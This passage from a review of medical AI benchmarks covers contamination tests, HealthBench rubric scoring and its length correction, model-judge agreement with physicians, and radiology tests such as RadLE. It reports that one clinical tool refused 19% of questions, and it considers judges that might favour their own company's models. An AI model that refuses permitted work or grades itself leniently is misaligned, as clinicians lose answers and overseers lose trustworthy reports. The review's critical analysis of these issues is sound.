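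Lasik and colleagues also found that models did no better on older English-language editions of the exams than on recent ones. They concluded that there was little contamination, but still judged the exam scores unreliable because accuracy fell sharply when they altered the format. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) used the same quiz on the text of its Polish specialist exam questions and also found negligible contamination. It advises some caution because the quiz's prompt identifies the dataset by name, and this dataset isn't an established benchmark that a model could recognise.

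### How reliable the statistical tests are

Other tests look at a whole set of questions instead of single items. Dataset inference, for example, compares a model's probabilities on the suspect questions with those on similar questions known to be new. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models. Only 201 of the 335 verdicts that could be checked against known training data were correct.

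Dataset inference failed to detect MedQA's training questions in any of the seven medical models tested, though their developers had tuned them on public medical questions. It detected MedMCQA's training questions in four of the seven. It also correctly found that none of the models had trained on the test questions. For MedQA, this is weak evidence that the method works, because a method that always returned "no" would have produced the same results. On general benchmarks, dataset inference flagged questions that had not been used for training, possibly because they differed in style or difficulty from the comparison questions. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that a developer's open record of its training data is better evidence than any of these tests.

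The order of the questions can also reveal a leak. A model trained on a benchmark's downloaded file may assign the questions a higher probability in the file's order than in a random order. Xu and colleagues used this test on 4,999 questions from a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a medical image benchmark. The test was positive for all five small open models they tested, including MedGemma 4B, but not for BLIP-2, an older model without medical training. For VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, they found no sign of contamination in any of the four models tested.

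Two other tests, both based on unusually high probabilities for single items, seemed to show contamination of SLAKE. But they gave the same result for BLIP-2, which is very unlikely to have trained on medical benchmarks. Without BLIP-2 as a control, the researchers might have reported a leak that the tests could not establish.

### LiveMedBench: cases from after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorized a question that someone wrote after its training data ended. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, therefore collect new cases every week from four online communities where verified physicians answer questions. Two are in English (iCliniq and the Student Doctor Network) and two in Chinese (DXY and Medlive). They keep text-only threads from January 2023 onwards that have at least one reply from a verified physician. Language models then process each thread in three steps:

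1. The "Screener" separates the patient's facts, the question and the physician's advice. It drops the thread if any of the three is missing.
2. The "Validator" checks that the question is a medical one, that the thread contains more than half of the facts needed to answer it, and that the advice agrees with guidelines and published research. A single piece of contradicted advice rules the case out.
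3. The "Controller" compares every remaining fact with the original thread, in case an earlier step invented something, and writes up the case.

Another model turns the physician's advice into scoring criteria, with positive weights for good content and negative weights for errors. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that apply, divided by the sum of the positive weights, and can't fall below zero. Suppose a case has three positive criteria, worth 8, 5 and 3 points, and a penalty of 6 points for suggesting antibiotics for a viral infection. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but suggests antibiotics scores (8 + 3 − 6) / 16, or 0.31.

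By February 2026 the benchmark had 2,756 cases. Of the 38 models tested, GPT-5.2 scored highest with 39.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 38.5%. Thirty-two of the 38 scored lower on cases from after their training cutoffs than on all cases. Kimi K2 had the largest drop, 3.99 points. These tests predate GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

The reported drops are smaller than the difference between old and new cases, because the full set includes the new ones. If a share *q* of the cases is new, the difference is the reported drop divided by 1 − *q*. If half the cases were new, a four-point drop would mean an eight-point difference.

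Yan and colleagues attribute the drops to contamination and outdated knowledge together. To see how much outdated knowledge matters, they gave six models access to medical reference material for the cases from January 2026:

| Model | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026, with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
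| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

The references made up for the whole drop in Qwen3 14B's score and most of the drop in Grok 4.1's, which suggests that the drops came more from missing knowledge than from a lack of leaked answers. But references might have raised scores on the older cases too, and the table doesn't include that comparison. The new cases may also have been harder. A model whose training ended before 2023 could serve as a control, because all the cases would be new to it. If its score also fell on the recent cases, contamination could not be the reason. The drops could also be due to chance. If the cases were spread evenly over the 37 months, only about 75 would date from January 2026, and an average over so few cases has a margin of error of several points.

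The paper's title calls LiveMedBench "contamination-free", which is true only of cases posted after a model's training cutoff. GPT-5.2's cutoff is August 2025, so its 39.2% score includes cases from more than two and a half years of posts that could have been in its training data. Its score on later cases is less likely to reflect training on the test cases, but it is based on fewer cases.

### Private and public tests

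Benchmarks can also protect their items by keeping them private, as the radiology benchmark RadLE does. A private set can also help check results from public tests. According to the *Peer Review File* of the June 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, a reviewer objected that the models might have trained on MedQA and HealthBench, the two public benchmarks in the original manuscript. The researchers responded by adding 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked an internal chatbot. Twelve clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 3.52, while the medical products OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI averaged 3.24 and 3.17.

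The general models beat the medical products on both the public tests and the private questions, so contamination is unlikely to be the main reason for their lead. The private questions don't show whether the MedQA scores are inflated. A leak could have added a point or two to Gemini's score of 97.4% without changing which group scored higher.

The drawback of private items is that outsiders can't check them. Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Opus 5.5 to review the answer keys for the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, and it classified 65 of the keys as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. If the benchmark had been private, only its owner could have done this review. Privacy also depends on the companies whose models are tested, because testing a hosted model requires sending the questions to the company's servers.

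MedMCQA publishes its test questions but hides the answers. This is a partial solution, but researchers must submit their results to the official leaderboard to get a score. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend keeping a private set of questions, adding new ones on a dated schedule, and reporting separate scores for questions newer than a model's training cutoff. If benchmark builders also published each private set once they stopped using it, outsiders could check the old answer keys while the current questions stayed hidden. This would require a steady supply of new questions, which is expensive when physicians have to write them.

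## Grading open-ended answers with rubrics and model judges

A physician writes a multiple-choice question and its answer key once, but someone has to judge every open-ended answer from every model, and two good replies to the same patient may have hardly a sentence in common. Benchmark builders therefore use a rubric, usually written by physicians, which breaks a good answer into criteria that a grader can check one at a time. The grader is often a model judge, a language model that reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met.

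### From criteria to a score

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) describes one way to write a rubric. A clinician writes a case and the ideal answer to it. The team splits that answer into non-overlapping criteria, each making a single claim, and weights each criterion from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician then checks whether the criteria are defensible and whether any are missing.

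HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark of this kind, also has criteria with negative points, as LiveMedBench does. Suppose that the woman in the warfarin question tells a chatbot about her symptoms and medicines, and asks what to take for a sore knee. An invented rubric for the reply could look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met by the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get a clotting test today | +10 | Yes |
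| Explains that the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin | +5 | Yes |
| Asks about signs of internal bleeding, such as black stools | +3 | No |
| Suggests ibuprofen or aspirin for the knee | −8 | Yes |

As on LiveMedBench, the points earned are divided by the positive points available:

(10 + 5 − 8) / (10 + 5 + 3) = 7/18, or 39%

Without the ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in someone on warfarin, the reply would have scored 15/18, or 83%.

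Under this rule, good advice can make up for dangerous advice. A reply that met all three positive criteria but still suggested ibuprofen would score 56%, the same as a reply that only told her to get tested. Med Evidence Bench, which gives no points to an answer with a listed dangerous error, would give the first reply zero. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese cases, also sets thresholds that an answer has to reach instead of using HealthBench's compensatory scoring.

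A rubric also covers only the mistakes its writer thought of. The penalty mentions only ibuprofen and aspirin, so if the reply recommended ginkgo for the bruises, a judge who just goes through the list would deduct nothing, even though this herbal remedy may also increase the risk of bleeding. A physician reading the whole reply might notice the mistake.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), it consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and the model has to write the best possible reply to the user's last message. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The conversations cover 26 specialties, 49 languages and seven themes, from emergency medicine to global health, according to The Decoder. The grading criteria assess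 accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and instruction following.

The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. TechRound reports that a criterion can be worth up to 10 points or carry a penalty, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is the judge. OpenAI uses a model judge because a physician who spent 30 seconds on each criterion would need about 400 hours to grade one model.

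HealthBench has two smaller versions. HealthBench Consensus keeps only 34 important criteria that several physicians had validated, and HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected because leading models did badly on them. In OpenAI's tests from 2025, o3 scored 59.8% on the full benchmark and 31.6% on Hard, while GPT-4o scored 32.0% and 0.0%. The floor of zero seems to apply only to the average, so single conversations can score below zero. If negative scores had counted as zero, a few good answers among the 1,000 would probably have lifted GPT-4o's average on Hard above 0.0%. TechRound, however, describes the score for each conversation as lying between 0 and 1.

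Nigam Shah of Stanford, who works on MedHELM, told Fierce Healthcare (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*) that grading against physicians' criteria was a very good method. He also said HealthBench complements MedHELM by covering situations outside health systems.

### HealthBench Professional and the scores from 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians who want help with a patient, a document or medical research. Its 525 cases were chosen from 15,079 conversations. About a third come from physicians who were trying to find the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model gives most clinicians poor replies.

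At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1. Physicians who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7. OpenAI's headline result was 59.0, but about 11 of those points came from the product. Without it, GPT-5.4 led Claude by about one point.

Newer scores appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report from September that predates the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI later corrected Astra's results because it had misconfigured the first run. These are the corrected figures, adjusted for the length of the answers:

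| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

Scores on Professional rose by 13 points from GPT-5.5 to Astra, while scores on the original HealthBench rose by less than two. OpenAI believes the original is approaching a noise ceiling, a level above which errors and disagreements in the grading hide any further improvement. The older results fit this explanation, since Astra scored 56.9 on HealthBench before the adjustment for length, slightly less than o3 had scored in 2025. So a benchmark can stop separating the leading models at a score below 60, far lower than the 95% at which MedQA became saturated. On Consensus, where several physicians agreed on the criteria, all three models score above 95. Some of the points models lose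 on the full benchmark may depend on one physician's preferences, though the Consensus criteria could also be easier to meet.

Other testers can run HealthBench, for instance with Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, but small differences in the set-up can affect scores. In 115 of the 525 Professional cases, the user sends a second message that refines the question. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system made of several models, reports that OpenAI's public reference code passes only the last message to the model. A model tested this way would lose points for not using facts from earlier messages, which it never received.

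### Long answers

A longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. If a model adds a paragraph on every possible complication, some of it will probably match something the physician listed in the rubric. A physician grading with the same rubric would also find more criteria met, so the model judge isn't the cause. The extra text lowers the score only if it contains a mistake that the rubric penalizes.

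OpenAI corrects for this by subtracting points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adding points to shorter ones. If *L* is the average length in characters, then

adjusted score = raw score − *c* × (*L* − 2,000) / 500

where *c* is 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 2.99 for the original HealthBench. GPT-6 Astra's answers on Professional averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 becomes 68.2 − 1.47 × 2.37 = 64.7. GPT-5.5 wrote 3,818 characters on average and lost more than five points.

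OpenAI estimated *c* by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how much the score rose with length (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). The correction may therefore fit other companies' models less well. If another model's extra sentences are more useful than those of the OpenAI models, the formula deducts points that the model earned by giving better advice. Still, the adjusted score is better for comparing models, since a developer could otherwise gain several points just by making answers longer.

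### Five difficult cases

Ismail and colleagues used their rubrics on a much smaller set of cases, published in July 2026. Clinicians wrote five scenarios with 184 criteria in total:

- a cardiac arrest during brain surgery on a patient lying face down
- digoxin poisoning in a patient with heart failure
- kidney injury and aspirin-type poisoning that looks like pneumonia
- a ruptured aorta in a hospital without vascular surgeons
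- pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder, in a woman with severe asthma who is expecting twins

Clinicians also did the final grading. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 47% of the weighted points on average, GPT-5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. In the kidney case, none of the three explained that the patient's combination of painkiller, diuretic and blood pressure drug had injured the kidneys, which then cleared the poison more slowly. In the heart failure case, a blood marker of strain on the heart had fallen from 1,240 to 680, but none of the models used this as evidence that the patient no longer had too much fluid.

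These results show that leading models can miss important inferences, but give little indication of how often. Ismail and colleagues kept a case only if the three models averaged less than 60% on it, so low scores were guaranteed. Five cases are also too few to rank the models. Claude led GPT-5.4 by 12, 18, 20 and 5 points on four cases and trailed by 12 on the other. Its average lead is about nine points, with a 95% interval from roughly −7 to +25. The 184 criteria don't help much, because a model that misses one criterion in a case tends to miss others. The pre-eclampsia case alone, where the models scored between 7% and 12%, lowers each average by about eight points. Ismail and colleagues call the differences descriptive and the study preliminary.

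They describe their central finding as an inversion of clinical priority. The models met 80% to 90% of the criteria with a weight of 1 but only 32% to 42% of those with a weight of 5. The full results look less like an inversion:

| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
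| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

The models did about equally badly at every level of importance from weight 3 upwards. They did better only on the 11 criteria with the lowest weights, many of which probably concern format, since the models met all the criteria for style and 88% of those for following instructions. The models were good at producing the requested document but much worse at the medicine in it, which a busy reader could easily miss.

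No model met 55 of the 108 critical criteria, but 33 of those 55 belong to the pre-eclampsia case. Without that case, the share of critical criteria that no model met drops from 51% to 31%. The main issue in the case was whether to use labetalol, a blood pressure drug that can narrow the airways, in a patient with asthma. The models ruled the drug out because of the asthma, but the rubric required them to call the asthma a relative contraindication and weigh the drug's benefit against its risk. Ismail and colleagues support this requirement with a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received labetalol intravenously. But most of the women in that study did not, and another obstetrician might have accepted an answer that chose an alternative. The rubrics also follow mainly British and American guidelines.

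### How closely judges agree with physicians

The same study tested GPT, Gemini and Claude as judges. Each graded all the answers, making 552 decisions, and they agreed with the clinicians on 92.8%, 93.7% and 94.6% of them, respectively. Since the clinicians marked only 38% of the criteria as met, a judge that always marked "not met" would have agreed with them 62% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be high, between about 0.85 and 0.89, if the judges marked criteria as met about as often as the clinicians did. However, the clinicians reconsidered any decision that at least two judges disagreed with. If Ismail and colleagues calculated agreement after this step, some of it comes from clinicians who changed their decisions to match the judges.

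Larger benchmarks usually report the macro-F1, which makes it harder to score well by always giving the commoner label. For each of the labels "met" and "not met", the tester calculates

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of criteria that both the judge and the physician gave that label, *FP* is the number that only the judge gave it, and *FN* is the number that only the physician gave it. The macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Suppose a physician marks 90 of 100 criteria as met and the judge marks all 100 as met. They agree on 90% of the criteria, but F1 is 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so the macro-F1 is only 0.47.

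HealthBench's judge has a macro-F1 of 0.709, while Zhao and colleagues report 0.930 for the judge on Med Evidence Bench. Part of the difference may come from the criteria, since it is easier to settle whether an answer gives the right FIB-4 value than whether it explains uncertainty well enough for a worried parent. Physicians find such questions hard too. In five of HealthBench's seven themes, the judge agreed with physicians better than the average physician did. Ismail and colleagues note that on MedHELM, agreement was 0.47 between the panel of model judges and clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These judges are about as good as another physician, though physicians aren't very reliable graders on some criteria.

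Random grading errors do limited damage to a comparison. If a judge mislabels a share *e* of the criteria at random, and all criteria are worth the same, an answer that really meets a share *p* of them will on average score

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

If *e* is 7%, a perfect answer would score 93%, and a true difference of 10 points between two models would shrink to 8.6 points. With enough items, the models would still rank in the same order. Errors that favour one model are more serious, because adding items doesn't remove them and they can occur even when macro-F1 is high. For example, a judge could agree with physicians 93% of the time and still make most of its mistakes in favour of models from its own company.

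These agreement figures don't show whether this happens. A tester could check by having physicians and a judge model from each company grade the same answers, then comparing whether each judge's scores exceed the physicians' by more for its own company's models than for other companies' models.

### OpenAI's models on OpenAI's test

OpenAI writes HealthBench's rubrics, supplies the judge and competes on the benchmark. MDIA warns of conflicts of interest when a company that sells models also issues the test. OpenAI's models may have an advantage even if the company never trains on the test items. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. Their feedback becomes rubrics and informs how ChatGPT responds to health questions. If these physicians prefer a certain style of answer, OpenAI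 may teach that style to its models and reward it in its tests.

In the same document, whether GPT-5.5 Instant does better than physicians depends on the method of comparison. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, and a separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above theirs. But on HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 in August 2026, below the physicians' 43.7. Both results can be right because the two tests use different conversations, and Professional has far more difficult ones.

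### General models against clinical tools

The problem of OpenAI's triple role came up in the peer review of *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* study. The study compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench conversations and the 100 private questions from NYU Langone.

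In the first version of the paper, GPT-4.1 was the only judge on HealthBench, and GPT-5 scored highest. A reviewer called this circular because OpenAI had made the judge, the benchmark and the top-scoring model, and objected that no physician had checked any of the answers. The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and added the NYU Langone questions, graded by blinded clinicians. The reviewer replied that some circularity remained, because the judges were also among the models being tested, and that the clinicians' ratings should be the main evidence. The researchers agreed and now describe the HealthBench results as supplementary.

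In one study, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% on HealthBench, about 30 points more than the newer GPT-6 Astra scored in OpenAI's own tests. The study used only conversations with a single user message, gave the general models web search and had different judges. Whatever the cause, a gap this large means that HealthBench scores from different testers can't be compared.

Three of the twelve clinicians rated each answer to the NYU Langone questions for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results. After the reviewer asked for an error analysis, the researchers sorted the clinicians' notes on low-rated answers by type of problem. A note could count under more than one type.

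| System | Average rating (1 to 4) | Problems in clinicians' notes | Of these, safety-critical omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 21 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 19 | 4 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 33 | 8 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 52 | 12 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 20 | 3 |

The clinicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20. But all twelve clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical products, so a few unusual raters are unlikely to explain the difference. The differences among the three general models were not significant.

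OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers suggest that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. Their error analysis only partly supports this. Of OpenEvidence's 52 problems, 13 were disorganised answers, but 15 were incomplete content and 12 were safety-critical omissions. These counts are rough because the notes behind them were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards.

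The reviewer also objected that the researchers had typed questions into the clinical products through a browser but reached the general models through a programming interface, so hidden instructions and length limits could differ. The researchers answered that the clinical products had no such interface. They declined to equalise the length of the answers, arguing that long-winded answers are a real drawback for clinicians. This defence is good for deciding which product to use but weaker for judging whether medical specialisation helps, since nobody outside the companies knows how the clinical products work. The researchers removed a broad claim about specialisation and limited their conclusion to "particular tasks". They also cited NOHARM, a safety benchmark on which, as another reviewer had noted, a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one.

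Timing may also have favoured the general models. Between the two versions of the paper, the researchers replaced GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with newer models, which they ran in February 2026. They ran the clinical products partly in autumn 2025 and partly in February 2026. If the MedQA and HealthBench results use the autumn answers, they compare new general models with older versions of the clinical products.

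The clinicians found no significant differences in how often the systems gave harmful or invented information. With 100 questions, this is weak reassurance, because a system that gave no harmful answers in the sample could still have a true rate of up to about 3%.

UpToDate's low average may come more from refusals than from bad answers. It declined to answer 19% of the questions, against 1% to 3% for the general models and OpenEvidence. If the clinicians gave each refusal the lowest rating, UpToDate's average on the questions it did answer would be (3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81, or about 3.7, as good as Gemini's. This fits the error analysis, which leaves out refusals and shows about as many problems for UpToDate as for GPT-5.2. Refusals would still annoy a clinician who needs an answer quickly, but they are easier to notice than a missing warning.

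## Radiology: reading images, naming diagnoses and writing reports

For a CT scan, a radiologist scrolls through a hundred or more slices, compares them with the patient's earlier scans, reads the referring doctor's request and writes a report. If the scan shows a bleed in the brain, the radiologist phones the ward. Radiology benchmarks test pieces of this work, usually after a person has done some of the rest:

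| Kind of test | What the model receives | What it must produce | What a person has already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board question | A few images, usually a short history, and answer options | A letter | Chosen the images and narrowed down the diagnoses |
| Spot diagnosis | One image | One diagnosis | Chosen an image that shows the disease |
| Finding labels | A chest X-ray | The findings present, from a fixed list | Drawn up the list |
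| Report generation | Chest X-rays, sometimes with the reason for the request | A written report | Limited the task to one type of examination |

None of these tests asks the model to decide whom to call, or how soon.

In *ABRA* (May 2026), a benchmark in which models operate a radiology image viewer, models marked lesions far better when the testers supplied the findings. With that help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an outcome score of 1.00 and GPT-5.4 had 0.98. When the models had to find the lesions themselves, the same two scored 0.02 and 0.03, and the best of the ten models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.25. The models could work the viewer's controls, so the gap mostly reflects how well they read the images. They did better at assigning BI-RADS categories, which grade how suspicious a breast image is. Claude scored 0.64 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32 without help, perhaps because a category is much easier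 to guess than the position of a lesion.

### Board exams and the Case of the Day

Models do well on exam-style radiology questions. On one board exam with many images, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 76.0% and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.0%, compared with 72.9% for the average human examinee. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, solved 59% of the "Case of the Day" diagnostic puzzles set by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a result not statistically different from that of expert radiologists.

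Exam writers choose images that show the disease. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* describes 233 questions with 477 images, or about two each. The answer options also help the model. GPT-4o scored 59% on 222 image-based board questions, but only 19.9% in another study that gave it only the images. The two studies used different cases, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

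### Radiology's Last Exam

In September 2025, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India published *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), a test without answer options or patient histories. Two board-certified radiologists chose its 50 difficult cases from submissions by colleagues at several institutions. Each case is a single image (24 CT, 13 MRI and 13 X-ray) and had to have one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Models were instructed to give the most specific diagnosis on a single line, without expressing any uncertainty. An exact match earned 1 point and a partly correct answer half a point. The lab keeps the images private.

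| Readers, August 2025 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists (four) | 83% |
| Radiology trainees (four) | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

More reasoning time hardly improved GPT-5's score. Through the API, it scored 25% at low reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, while the average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

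The trainees' overall average of 45% is inconsistent with their averages by type of image, which were 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. An overall average can't be lower than all of its parts, and weighting these figures by the number of images gives 56%. The same calculation gives 87% for the radiologists instead of the reported 83%, but it matches the reported averages for the models.

This discrepancy affects a later result. In November 2025 the lab ran Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 images. The model scored 51% in Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* calls it the first general model to do better than trainees. If the trainees averaged 56%, the model scored below them in the web interface and about level with them through the programming interface.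 Even if they averaged 45%, its lead of six or twelve points is within the margin of error, which is about 14 points for 50 cases. The improvement over GPT-5 is much clearer, since the score nearly doubled in three months on the same images. In a case of an inflamed appendix, GPT-5 had alternated between two kinds of bowel obstruction and Crohn's disease before giving the wrong answer, whereas Gemini located the appendix, described the inflammation around it and ruled out five similar conditions.

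Datta and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and sorted the mistakes into three groups, with examples from GPT-5:

- **Perceptual errors.** The model misses a finding, invents one or puts it in the wrong place. In a patient whose left ureter ballooned into the bladder, GPT-5 missed the ballooning. It reported cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease.
- **Interpretive errors.** The model sees the finding but draws the wrong conclusion, or stops too early. GPT-5 noticed a raised collarbone, the sign of an injury at the top of the shoulder, and diagnosed a dislocation of the shoulder joint itself.
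- **Communication errors.** The conclusion contradicts the description. GPT-5 described over-inflated lungs and then called the chest X-ray normal.

The taxonomy adds four biases that may contribute to such errors. One is framing, which Datta and colleagues illustrate with a foot that had two abnormal connections between bones. GPT-5 identified both but gave only one as its diagnosis, probably because the prompt demanded a single answer, so the mistake is partly due to the test's design. The paper doesn't count how often each error occurred, so it can't establish which one a developer should fix first. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

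### RadLE 2.0 and the value of abstaining

The first RadLE required every reader to name a diagnosis. RadLE 2.0, from 2026, lets readers answer "I don't know" and asks for a confidence level from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The lab tested 16 models on 200 cases. The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models, nearly matching the radiologists. The results predate GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

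A short calculation shows how two readers with similar accuracy can end up so far apart. Suppose that an answer earns *s* points if it is right and loses *s* points if it is wrong, and that the probability of its being right is *p*. The expected gain is

*ps* − (1 − *p*)*s* = *s*(2*p* − 1)

This is positive only if *p* is above one half. Below that, a reader does better by abstaining. Take an invented model that is right on 80% of 100 easier cases and 20% of 100 harder ones, with 10 points at stake in each case:

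| | Answers everything | Abstains on the harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong | 100 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 100 |
| Share of all cases diagnosed correctly | 50% | 40% |
| Points | 0 | 600 |

Abstaining lowers the model's accuracy but raises its score by 600 points. The CRASH Lab reports that several real models would also have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open-weight and medical models in particular answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

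The calculation also shows why 988.7 points can't be converted into an accuracy. Readers could earn about that many either by answering every case with full confidence and getting about 75% right, or by getting half the cases right and abstaining on the rest.

Rules of this kind have a weakness if the stake simply rises with the stated confidence. When *p* is 0.6, the expected gain is 0.2*s*, which is largest at the highest possible stake. A reader who is 60% sure should therefore claim to be certain. Whether RadLE 2.0 has this problem depends on how many points it gives for the middle confidence levels. One solution is to let *s* run from 0 to 1 and deduct *s*²/2 from every answer, right or wrong. The expected gain is then

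*s*(2*p* − 1) − *s*²/2

and is largest at *s* = 2*p* − 1. A reader who is 60% sure should stake 0.2, and one who is 90% sure should stake 0.8, so honest confidence pays best. At full stake, a wrong answer costs 1.5 points and a right one earns 0.5.

Equal rewards and penalties also imply that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If the penalty for a wrong answer is *k* times the reward for a right one, answering raises the expected score only when *p*, the probability of being right, is above *k*/(*k* + 1). With a penalty nine times the reward, the threshold is 90%. But abstaining in a hospital creates work for a radiologist, who then has to read the case. RadLE 2.0 has a separate handover index that takes account of how many cases a model answers reliably by itself and whether it passes on the uncertain ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on this index.

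A threshold is useful only if the model's confidence is informative. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), researchers covered the part of each chest X-ray that a box marked as containing the finding. This changed only 20.5% to 27.7% of the correct answers that image-using models had given when the finding was present. On average, the models had been less confident in the answers that changed than in those that stayed the same, so high confidence was no sign that an answer depended on the marked region. The result is weaker evidence that the models ignored the finding itself, because the finding must often have remained visible. Two radiologists checked 120 of the boxes, and one judged that only 58 covered the finding's main location, the other only 47. The radiologists' own rates of changed answers also differed almost threefold, and the models'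 rates fell between them.

A model that sounds convincing can mislead the radiologists who work with it. In a chest imaging study described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, better explanations from the model made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. Readers with more expertise were somewhat less likely to be misled.

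### Selected images, whole scans and routine cases

RadLE uses single images, so it does not test whether a model can search through a scan. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) introduces RadM-Bench, which tests this ability. Half of its 720 cases are English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public collection, and the other half are routine cases in Chinese from a teaching hospital.

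The model lists five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists give each diagnosis a quality mark *S* from 0 to 3, and the positions in the list have weights *W* of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, from first to last. The score for the case is the largest product *W* × *S*. In one example, the patient has hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder, in the small bowel. "Angioedema" earns 1, "hereditary angioedema" earns 2, and a diagnosis that also gives the location and the missing enzyme inhibitor earns 3. A complete diagnosis in third place scores 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, more than the 1.0 for "angioedema" alone in first place.

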